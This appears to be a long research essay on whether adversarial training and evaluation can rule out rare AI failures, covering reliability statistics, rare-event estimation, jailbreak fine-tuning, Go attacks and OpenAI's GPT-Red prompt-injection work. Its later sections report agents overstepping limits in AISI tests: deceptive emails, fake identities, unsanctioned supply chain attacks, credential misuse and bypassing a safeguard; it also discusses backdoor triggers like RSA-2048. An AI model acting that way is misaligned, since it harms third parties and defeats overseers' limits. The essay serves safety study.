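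Statisticians use the rule of three to bound a failure rate without choosing a prior. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. To derive this, let q be the failure rate, so that the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q ≈ 3/n. If the rate were higher, n trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time. After a million trials without a failure, the limit is three failures per million, and a rate at that limit would still produce about 30 failures in ten million conversations.

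These calculations need n fresh cases run on the finished model, since even an assistant made of patches would pass its trained situations again.

### The argument from flight software

Engineers met the same problem when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered systems with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system at that limit would fail about once every 10¹⁰ hours on average, so a test of a single copy would take an average of over 1.1 million years to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but one failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

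Butler and Finelli then asked whether repeatedly finding and fixing bugs could reach the target sooner. They used data from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time from six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the first removal and the sixth. To meet the target, a flight system that handles ten inputs a second must fail on fewer than about three inputs in 10¹⁵. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years to find. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

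Adversarial training faces the same difficulty when each remaining failure takes longer to find than the last, as in Christiano's example. Searching for failures finds them sooner than waiting for them to occur. But researchers can't use how quickly the search finds failures to estimate how often they would occur in ordinary use, unless they know how much more likely the search makes them.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that receives only one input a day. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops from over a million years to 1.3 years. Language models share part of this advantage, because developers can run many conversations at once and don't have to wait for users. The advantage disappears when the service is large. By Hubinger's formula, a developer who wants at most a 1% risk of a catastrophic failure in a year of operation has to test about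 99 years' worth of traffic without a catastrophic failure, regardless of volume. Someone or something also has to judge every output correctly.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered other kinds of evidence, including models of a system's structure and a record of good engineering practice. They concluded that combining sources of evidence can justify claims of higher reliability, but not high enough to solve the problem for complex software. Their conclusion does not rule out useful measurements at lower levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

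The argument concerns what testing can establish and does not show that software is unreliable. Littlewood observed that even if a system reached such extreme reliability, nobody could confirm it in an acceptable time. Similarly, an assistant could have a flawless disposition to be honest, but its developers might not have a long enough test record to prove it.

### The reply from learning theory

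Hubinger's formula assumes that the model stays the same as cases are observed. But training selects a model because it fits the data, and a poor model might fit by luck. Learning theory accounts for this by counting the models that training could have selected.

Let H be a finite class of |H| rules, chosen before anyone sees the data. The training set contains n situations sampled independently from one distribution. A rule makes an error when it gives the wrong answer.

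1. A rule with an error rate above ε gets one random situation right with probability below 1 − ε. It gets all n right with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).
2. H contains at most |H| such rules. The chance that any of them fits all the data is therefore below |H| × e^(−εn).
3. Set this chance equal to δ, the risk one is willing to take of an unlucky sample, and solve for ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H that fits all the data has an error rate of at most

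ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n.

Suppose H contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules, the most that 1,000 bits can distinguish, and let n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01. Then ln|H| = 1,000 × 0.693 = 693 and ln(1/δ) = 4.6, so the error rate is at most 697.6/100,000, or about 0.7%. The bound is small even though there are far more rules than samples, because the number of rules enters only through its logarithm. If H contained just one rule, ln|H| would be zero, and δ = 0.05 would give the rule of three again.

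This answers the problem of the untouched situations if the class is small enough. In the example with 20 features, ln|H| is about 727,000 for the class of all possible rules, so a million samples guarantee only an error rate below 73%, which is worse than guessing. If the training process can produce only rules that fit in 1,000 bits, the same million samples guarantee an error rate below 0.07%. The guarantee is stronger because the rules are restricted, since the data are the same.

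Counting every possible rule makes the bound far too loose for a large language model. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights could in principle be any of 2 to the power of 112 billion rules, so guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% would take nearly eight trillion independent samples. A refinement assigns each rule h a share u(h) of the allowance δ before training, with the shares totaling at most 1. This replaces ln|H| with ln(1/u(h)), which is small for rules given a large share. If training reliably finds rules that are simple by a measure chosen in advance, the guarantee can be strong despite the number of weights. But this depends on training having the right kind of inductive bias, which the bound can't provide.

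Even a strong bound of this type limits only the average error rate. Suppose 0.5% of conversations ask the assistant about a serious mistake of its own. If the assistant lies in all of these conversations and is honest everywhere else, its error rate is 0.5%, which satisfies a limit of 0.7%. An assistant that instead got the same number of recipes slightly wrong would also satisfy it. An attacker who knows which questions produce errors can ask those questions deliberately.

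The bound also depends on deployment matching training. If every kind of situation is at most K times as common in deployment as in training, the error rate in deployment can be as high as K × ε. In the example of the lying assistant, a new product used mostly by agents reporting on their own work could raise the share of such conversations from 0.5% to 50%, and the error rate would rise with it. If a situation has zero probability in training but occurs in deployment, no value of K is large enough, so there is no guarantee. Hubinger similarly argues that building acceptable behaviour into the training objective gives at best an average guarantee, and only without distribution shift.

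In adversarial training, a search picks inputs in response to the model's earlier failures, so they are not independent samples from any fixed distribution. Developers can still draw fresh inputs from the attacker after training and apply the rule of three to the finished model. This would give an upper limit on the failure rate for that attacker's inputs, but the rate under a new attacker could be far from that limit.

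### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

The rule of three uses only whether the model failed in each case. Researchers can get much more information from a language model by multiplying its token probabilities, which gives the probability of a particular harmful output without waiting for the model to write it. Jones, Tong and colleagues used this method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to predict failures in a large deployment from a small evaluation that contained none.

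Their method starts with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Results from the statistics of extremes suggest that, under fairly general conditions, −log Q(n) should shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), so that this relation becomes a straight line when plotted against log n. They fit the line to the ten riskiest queries in the evaluation and extend it to larger n.

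For instance, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its size. If it shrinks by the same factor at each further tenfold step, one query in 10,000 should exceed 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 should exceed 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%. An evaluation of 1,000 queries would probably show no failures, but this trend could already be estimated from its riskiest queries.

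To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with up to 90,000 others. For the riskiest query in the larger set, 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true elicitation probability. Underestimates matter because they give a developer false confidence. Forecasts that fitted only the tail of the query scores underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

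The low probabilities also add up. If each of 500,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is over 99%. Jones and colleagues found in their data that the total risk of a harmful answer could be high even when no single query reliably elicited one.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes less compute than estimating the chance of any useful answer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled many full responses to each query and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also tried the method on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, and varied the instructions that set the model's role. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05 overall.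 It rose to 0.14 when no instructions in the evaluation had yet made the bad option the more likely choice, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

The method depends on failures becoming gradually more likely towards the riskiest queries. If a model misbehaves only when a query contains a particular password, every query without it may have a low elicitation probability, and the line through the top ten would not reveal the risk. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation and drew both from the same distribution. Attackers who adapt to the model would make the two distributions differ.

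### Estimating failures that nobody has found

The Alignment Research Center has worked on a more general version of this problem, which it calls low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how likely a model is to produce an output that a given test marks as catastrophic, on inputs drawn from a precisely defined distribution, even when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling.

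Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a small-scale case using language models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or of Python code. In place of a catastrophe, they used a single target token and asked how often the model would rate it the most likely next token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, and chose targets with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The estimation methods were limited to 65,536 runs.

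Importance sampling methods search for inputs that produce the target and then correct for having searched. Suppose the target appears only when two particular words occur together, and each independently has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in its place. The true probability is 10⁻⁸. A sampler that includes each word half the time will produce the target in a quarter of its runs. It weights each success by 10⁻⁸/0.25 = 4 × 10⁻⁸ to correct for making the combination more common. The average is then 0.25 × 4 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁸, the true probability.

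The other family needs no example of the failure. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) records the model's activations on ordinary inputs just before the model turns them into scores for tokens. It splits each activation into two parts and combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and QLD counts how many of those would produce the target. The method works well if the two parts are independent.

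Both families beat random sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. Wu and Hilton were still more interested in methods like QLD because of what happens when developers train a model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training, which is limited by the failures its search can find. An estimate that doesn't depend on finding a failure could in principle let developers train against failures that no search had found.

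They illustrate the difference with a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled string computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy because one can treat the output as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reused the same models and inputs and found a weakness in the earlier comparison. For the rarest targets, the input searches often found nothing and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined at zero, so they had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu replaced the measure with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimating a risk than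 overestimating it.

They also proposed a method that estimates the rare event's probability in stages. It starts with a population of artificial activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the target, replaces the others with slightly altered copies of the ones it kept, and repeats. If a tenth are kept at each of nine stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted roughly equally, the new method had the lowest error on the one-layer and four-layer models and about tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate rare events. A developer checking for catastrophes might reasonably prefer QLD for that reason.

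The new method assumes that activations follow a simple distribution, which the researchers fitted to real activations. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to places where the tails of that distribution were wrong. Both experiments concern single tokens in very small models, whereas the failures that worry developers involve long outputs or series of actions. Parulekar and Liu describe early research on more realistic outputs, in which Angell and colleagues (2026) push a model's activations towards unsafe answers, collect the harmful responses and then correct their estimates for the push. Each estimate applies to only one fixed query.

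The Alignment Research Center hopes to gain much more from knowing a network's structure. In an example from *Competing with sampling*, an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and about three million samples are enough to estimate it, whereas sampling for the catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸. But if the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A deceptive model might have this kind of hidden connection between conditions that look unrelated.

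The organisation's most recent results are for untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of a simple network with random weights without running it on any input. The algorithm tracks an approximate distribution of activations from layer to layer. With about as much computation as N random samples would need, it sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. But it relies on the near-regularity of random weights. Training creates specific dependencies that the algorithm would miss, and the organisation expects extending the method to trained networks to be much harder.

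ARC's plan for trained networks, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably small. This would require a distribution D that includes the situations of interest. Hilton's example in *Low probability estimation* (2025) is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Wu and Hilton suggest making D wide enough to give every possible deployment input at least some probability. But a wider D means estimating smaller probabilities. If a situation could be a billion times more common in deployment than under D, guaranteeing a deployment failure rate below one in a million requires showing that the rate under D is below one in 10¹⁵.

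David Matolcsi, who contributed to the theory behind Wu and Hilton's paper, doubts that the ambitious version can succeed. He argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda: Low Probability Estimation* (2025) that good estimates of this kind look extremely hard and may be impossible. He is more hopeful about using much simpler tools to improve adversarial training when the triggers for a failure are too rare to find, or when a scheming model has chosen them to be hard to find. Those estimates don't have to be accurate enough to certify a model as safe, as long as training against them makes the failures less likely.

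## Does training against known failures prevent new kinds of failure?

Adversarial training corrects failures that someone found before a model's release. Users and attackers will later find others, so the value of the training depends on how well each correction generalizes to them. In one set of small fine-tuning experiments, protection weakened as prompts became less similar to those used in training. In a much larger effort at OpenAI, protection extended to tasks and attacks held out of training, but most of the tests used the same attacker that had supplied the training data.

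### Five prompts on a circle

*The Evaluation Game* (Wang, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) models adversarial fine-tuning as a game between an evaluator and a trainer. In each round, the evaluator sends the model prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and the trainer fine-tunes the model on those prompts before the next round. The paper assumes that each training prompt protects the model against every prompt within a distance ε and against none beyond it. This sharp cutoff is a simplification, because the similarity K in the mathematics of a single training step can fall off gradually.

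The evaluator and the trainer each make new prompts only by transforming old ones, for example by rephrasing a request or asking for the answer in a different format. In the simplest version, every prompt is a point on a circle of circumference 1. The evaluator shifts old prompts 1/p of the way round the circle, and the trainer shifts them 1/q of the way.

Let p = 5 and q = 3, and measure positions in fifteenths. The evaluator's five prompts are at 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12, and it sends one per round in that order. The trainer adds each prompt to the training set and may also add copies shifted by 5 or 10. Neither 5 nor 10 is a multiple of 3, so a shifted copy never lands on one of the evaluator's prompts. The closest it can get is one fifteenth away. For example, a copy of the prompt at 0 can land at 5, next to the prompt at 6.

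If ε is 1/15 or less, the shifted copies cover none of the evaluator's prompts. The trainer can only wait for each prompt to arrive, so the evaluator gets five uncovered rounds. If ε is slightly larger, say 0.08 (1.2 fifteenths), the copies become useful. Wang and colleagues trace one such game:

| Round | Evaluator's prompt | Already covered? | What the trainer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No | 0 |
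| 2 | 3 | No | 3, and copies of 0 and 3 shifted to 10 and 13 |
| 3 | 6 | No | 6 |
| 4 | 9 | Yes, by the copy at 10 | Nothing needed |
| 5 | 12 | Yes, by the copy at 13 | Nothing needed |

The evaluator now gets three uncovered rounds. The trainer could do better still. Wang and colleagues point out that a shift in the first round would cover the third prompt in advance. If the trainer then added the copies at 10 and 13 in the second round, the evaluator would get only two uncovered rounds.

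The threshold of 1/15 comes from the general formula gcd(p, q)/(pq), where gcd is the greatest common divisor. The outcome therefore depends on whether the trainer varies prompts in the same way as the evaluator. A trainer who could shift prompts by fifths and add every shifted copy at once would cover all five of the evaluator's prompts after seeing the first, however small ε was, because the copies would match the other four exactly. So a developer can protect a model against unseen attacks even when each correction is very local, but only by guessing how attackers will vary the attacks they already have.

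Prompts don't lie on a circle, so the researchers checked whether rewriting a prompt resembles a shift inside a language model. They applied 13 kinds of rewriting to prompts and recorded the activations of seven models before and after. In the first layer, a simple rule that rescales the activations and adds a fixed shift accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in the results. In the last layer of several models, the shifts for adding and removing the same wording no longer cancelled out, so treating a rewrite as a shift fits some layers much better than others.

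### What 47 prompts taught three models

Wang and colleagues then tested the assumption that corrections are local. They took 47 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks, and fine-tuned three models of seven to eight billion parameters to refuse them. Each model saw 1,600 training examples, so each prompt appeared about 34 times. The researchers gave each model 2,999 held-out jailbreak prompts, sampled ten answers to each, and had a larger model judge whether each was a refusal. They also measured how far each held-out prompt was from the nearest training prompt in the original model's activations.

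The table shows the average refusal rates and the researchers' fitted levels for prompts close to and far from the training set. The fitted levels use the distance measure that gave the strongest effect.

| Model | Average before training | Average after training | After training, close prompts | After training, distant prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9% | 80.8% | 100% | 22% |
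| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 85.6% | 96% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 73.6% | 87% | 26% |

Distance from the training prompts affected refusal rates in all three models. Llama refused nearly every prompt that resembled a training prompt but only about a fifth of the distant ones, which is less than its average before training. Mistral's results are harder to reconcile with a sharp edge at ε, because it refused over half of even the distant prompts, compared with an average of 12% before training.

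The averages overstate how much the models would improve on jailbreaks in general, so their large rise doesn't show that 47 examples were enough to produce something close to a broad trait. The researchers chose 2,615 of the 2,999 test prompts because they were close to training prompts by at least one measure, and picked only 384 at random. They did this to get enough close prompts to measure the effect of distance.

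The size of the effect also depends on how one measures distance. When distance was measured from the activation at the last token, Llama's refusal rate fell from 89% to 49%, a much gentler decline. When it was measured from activations averaged over the whole prompt, distance hardly mattered for most of Mistral's test prompts. The fitted curves also describe refusal after training, not the gain from training, so they would include any slope that existed before training.

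The researchers fine-tuned the model with low-rank adaptation, which freezes a model's weights and trains a compact correction to them, and used its smallest setting for the main results. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, this setting trains 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Such a small correction could bias the result in either direction. It has little room for 47 separate fixes, which should favor broad effects, but 47 prompts also do little to make a model learn a general rule. The experiment used one set of training prompts, one random seed and one judge, and it can't show that a developer who trains on millions of varied attacks would get equally local fixes.

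The models do not seem to have simply learned to refuse more of everything. They refused at most one of 30 plain harmless requests, and their scores on a general knowledge test changed by no more than two percentage points. But jailbreaks are often long and elaborate, so a model that had learned to refuse anything elaborate would still have answered the plain requests.

Wang and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks "cannot distinguish a genuine fix from a memorized patch". Once developers have trained on a benchmark's prompts, or on close variants, a good score is weak evidence of how the model will handle other prompts. A better test is to have a new attacker try to make the trained model fail.

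### New attackers for defended Go programs

Researchers have trained against known failures in KataGo, the Go program that lost 97% of its games to FAR.AI's trained attacker. The best-known attack lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which the attacker then captures because KataGo does not react to the danger until it is too late. Human players can learn to see this danger, and it is easy to describe, so one might expect a strong program to learn it from examples.

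In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. First, they trained KataGo on positions that people had constructed to show the weakness. Second, they alternated for several rounds between training a new attacker against the current defender and training the defender against that attacker. Third, they replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a different design that might not share the weakness.

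Some of these defences worked against known attackers, but none withstood new attackers trained against the defended program. Most of the consistently successful new attackers used other versions of the ring attack, so the defended programs had not learned a general defence against even the one kind of failure they had trained on. This is stronger evidence for the patch view than the experiment with 47 prompts, because the Go programs had far more adversarial training and the rules of Go give an attacker far fewer options than ordinary language does.

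The study pointed to two gaps: each defence carried over poorly, and the attacks used in training lacked variety. Two years later, OpenAI tried to supply that variety in its work on language models, using several defenders and far more computing power.

### GPT-Red and its defenders

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a file, hoping the agent will obey it instead of the user. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model it had trained to write such attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) explains that ordinary collections of attacks are too small, so a model can learn to resist the patterns in them but remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

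They trained the attacker and the defenders together, as follows.

1. The algorithm picks an ordinary task for an agent, such as searching the web or editing code, and one of the defender models to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly have planted text, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send private data to an outside address.
3. The attacker writes an attack, tries it on the defender, sees what happens, and revises it as often as its budget allows.
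4. The attacker submits a final version. Automated checks give it no reward if the attack breaks the rules, for instance by changing text that a real outsider could not reach.
5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if the defender does what the attack asks, and the defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing its task.
6. The algorithm updates both models, and the next round begins.

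This procedure alternates between the two steps of the min-max objective, with a learned attacker doing the inner search. The attacks become harder as the defenders improve, so the defenders keep getting a training signal after they learn to handle the early attacks. Simple commands to disregard earlier instructions appeared early in training. More elaborate attacks appeared later, including text that imitates the defender's reasoning so that the defender treats it as its own.

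In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack. Training doesn't push an attacker to find a second weakness while the first keeps earning rewards. When there are many defenders that are strong against different attacks, no single method works on all of them, so the attacker has to find each defender's weak points. Wallace and colleagues checked this by training an attacker against nine defenders whose weights stayed fixed. They took attacks that had succeeded against one defender and replayed them on the other eight, and many failed.

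A controlled experiment gives the clearest evidence that this training helps. The researchers trained the same smaller model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model that wrote attacks without testing them, a fixed model that could test and revise them, and an attacker that learned during training. On held-out tests, the defender improved fastest and finished strongest against the attacker that learned. When the researchers updated only the attacker, it became good at beating that fixed defender but did worse against others.

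GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a main GPT-5 model. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to help train its next model, GPT-5.6.

### What OpenAI held out

Wallace and colleagues tested in several ways whether GPT-5.6's training carried over to attacks and tasks left out of it. They ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one collection of tasks from each kind of work, such as web search, and the whole field of agentic coding, in which an agent writes and runs software. On these sets, GPT-5.6's rate of successful defence rose above 50%, reaching 89% at its highest.

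Another test reused scenarios from a public competition in late 2025, in which people tried to plant instructions for AI agents. GPT-Red attacked each OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onwards in these scenarios and was allowed to test and revise its attacks. Its success rate fell with each generation and was below 4% for GPT-5.6.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, new task collections, agentic coding | GPT-Red for the stronger attacks; no other attacker named for the rest | More than 50%, and up to 89%, resisted |
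| New attacks in the competition's scenarios | GPT-Red | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Recorded attacks from the competition | People | None succeeded, after a check of one grading error |

GPT-Red therefore supplied both the training data and most of the tests. GPT-5.6 may have learned to recognise GPT-Red's habits, as Redwood's filter may have learned its contractors' habits. GPT-5.6 resisted all of the human attacks, which is some evidence against this. But people wrote those attacks for older models and could not revise them after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded.

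GPT-Red is still a strong attacker. In the competition's scenarios, it found working attacks against the older GPT-5.1 more often than the human participants had. After practising on a simulation, it also got an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, sell a newly ordered expensive item at the same price and cancel another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red has missed.

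None of the tests that Wallace and colleagues describe involved training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, which is how the Go programs were defeated. GPT-Red could question GPT-5.6 and adjust its attacks, but it had trained against models up to GPT-5.5. A 4% success rate could also be high enough for a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance, the attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within 17 attempts. Real attempts on the same task are probably not independent, and the test left out the separate safeguards that surround a released product.

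These are the company's own results, and GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many ways besides its training against GPT-Red. Models since GPT-5.2 had already trained against weaker versions of GPT-Red, so the decline across generations does not isolate GPT-Red's effect. The company says robustness "remains far from solved". GPT-Red has had less training on attacks through images, attacks spread over several messages, and attempts to obtain forbidden content.

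Even so, the results are hard to explain with patches that each cover only close variants of a training prompt, because the defender was tested on attacks in a field of work that its adversarial training had left out. But the tests covered only new tasks and new disguises for the same kind of attack, in which an outsider plants text that conflicts with what the user wants.

### Surrounded by training data, or beyond it

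Distance from the nearest training example only roughly predicts how hard a new situation will be, because direction matters too. Seth Herd, who worked for about two decades in a lab that built neural network models of the brain, makes this point in *Broadening the training set for alignment*. He pictures the training set as an island with a lake and a bay, surrounded by sea, and gives the example of a network that learns to recognise forks.

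If the network trains on forks with three and five tines, a fork with four is in the lake, because training examples surround it even though none has four tines. If the network trains on forks with three to five tines, a fork with six is in the bay. It resembles the training forks in material, shape and viewing angle, but falls outside their range on one dimension that matters. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is far out to sea. Herd thinks many AI evaluations test situations near the edge of the island, while developers hope for good behaviour much further out.

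The eight situations in which an assistant may admit or hide a problem show why the difference matters. Training on seven of them can leave out only the one where the user asks a direct question, the truth is unwelcome and the work involves tools. That situation is in a lake, because changing any one of its three features gives a trained situation. If training instead never includes tools, it leaves out four situations. Each has only one trained neighbour, the same situation without tools, so all four are in a bay.

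Suppose the assistant adds up one weight for each feature present and admits the problem if the total is positive. In the first case, each of the three features occurs alone in some training situation, so training has to make all three weights positive. Their sum is then positive too, and the assistant admits the problem in the missing situation. In the second case, training never changes the weight for tools. If that weight started at −3 and training raised the other two to 1, the total with all three features is −1, and the assistant hides the problem. A real network can also learn an exception for a particular combination of features, so it can fail in a missing situation even when the training data covers the situations around it.

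Herd concludes that developers should train models on the high-stakes decisions they worry about, even if they don't expect the next product to face them. His examples include a user who argues persuasively that a model should copy its own weights out of the developer's control, and a model that realises it could influence people to run the world in ways they would like better. He also suggests varying details that should make no difference, such as the length and setting of a conversation, so that the model learns to ignore them. He expects that including a small proportion of such examples would have little downside.

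This argument assumes that developers can aim coverage at the right dimensions, and it fits the GPT-Red evidence better than a plain count of examples does. More attacks on a single defender produced a narrow attacker, while defenders with different weaknesses produced a varied one. But Herd offers no experiment of his own and says it is unclear how much of the alignment problem broader training would solve.

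He also describes a way it could backfire. If developers reward a model for seeking power in most of its training and then teach it to conclude that it would never seek power, a model that reasons well might notice the contradiction and decide that it has been mistaken about its goals. Adding situations would not help in that case, because the training signals conflict. The proposal also does not directly address the possibility that training produces a model with goals of its own, which could behave well in the added situations for other reasons.

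### Does resistance to attackers bring restraint?

A model can do serious harm without obeying a planted instruction, for example by pursuing its user's task through means that nobody allowed. On Herd's map, this failure may be far from the island where GPT-Red trained its defenders. The defenders earned rewards for finishing the original task despite interference, and a model could learn to do that perfectly without learning which means of finishing it are off limits.

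The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) came across such behaviour in July 2026 while testing seven models over 122 runs on two simulated computer networks. According to OpenAI, the institute had told the agents to break into the simulated networks and retrieve a piece of data. The instructions identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems they were not. The agents had access to the real internet so they could download tools.

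Some agents used that access against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models sent deceptive emails, planted prompt injections of their own, and created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The researchers traced all 19 actions to "a few connected behaviors", so 19 is a poor measure of how many different things went wrong.

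AISI then tested for the same kind of behaviour in a simulation and published the results on 28 September. The institute looked for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker slips harmful code into software that other programs rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed an unsanctioned attack in none of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-6 Astra, the newest of the three, in 29.2%. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

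Help Net Security reports that AISI then tightened the instructions to permit attacks only on a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In these runs, asking for permission did not reliably stop the attack, although it looks like part of a disposition to respect limits.

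Over the same period, OpenAI's models became more robust to prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues found GPT-5.6 more robust than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. The three models rank in the opposite order on restraint in AISI's simulation, which is evidence that resistance to attackers does not guarantee restraint. The reversal does not show that training against prompt injections caused the overreach, or even that the training failed to reduce it, because the models differ in many other ways and nobody has published a version of Astra without that training for comparison.

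Greater ability probably explains some of the difference, since completing a supply chain attack takes skill. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) reports that Astra broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The break-in was the assigned task, so the test measured skill rather than restraint. Ability may not explain all of the difference, because AISI also found that Astra had a higher overall rate of unsanctioned attack activity than the older models, including steps short of a completed attack.

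By contrast, OpenAI's system card, its published document about a model's safety, describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. For its tests, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra drew 34 of the more serious flags for misaligned behaviour, about one in 1,600 tasks, and Sol drew 73, about one in 740. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a service's login credential and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. In another, it changed a script to get round a safeguard. Astra also drew more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, despite its lower total.

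Both findings can be true, because the two tests sampled very different situations. OpenAI's tasks resemble everyday programming, where few jobs give a model any reason to attack outsiders. AISI recreated conditions in which models had already overreached, and switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. On the proportion account of dispositions, the two tests put their weights w(c) on different cases. A company that wants a coding assistant for routine work has more reason to care about the first result, while the second matters more to one that plans to give an agent a difficult goal and internet access.

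AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, because Astra may have detected that the environment was simulated and behaved differently than it would in real use. AISI still thinks the model might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation, partly because of the earlier incidents.

AISI knew what kind of behaviour to look for because of the July incident. If OpenAI now trains its models on similar simulations, their scores should improve, but the test will then measure behaviour that the training covered. AISI says that a full assessment would also require finding failures that no earlier model has shown, which it calls "an urgent and open technical question".

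## What if the model can tell training from real use?

Training can correct a conditional policy only if the condition for misbehaving holds during training. If it never does, even a million more training situations would barely change the weights, because the model already gives the target answer in all of them. This is the strongest argument that coverage leaves a tail of uncovered situations, because it doesn't depend on developers running out of time or searching badly.

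### Conditions that are easy to check but hard to produce

Even a very good adversary might never find the condition that makes a model misbehave. Hubinger illustrates this in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* with an example from Christiano. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest, the product of two primes that nobody had published when Hubinger wrote in 2019. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those two primes. The model can check for them by multiplying two numbers and comparing the result with RSA-2048, but an adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to make the model misbehave.

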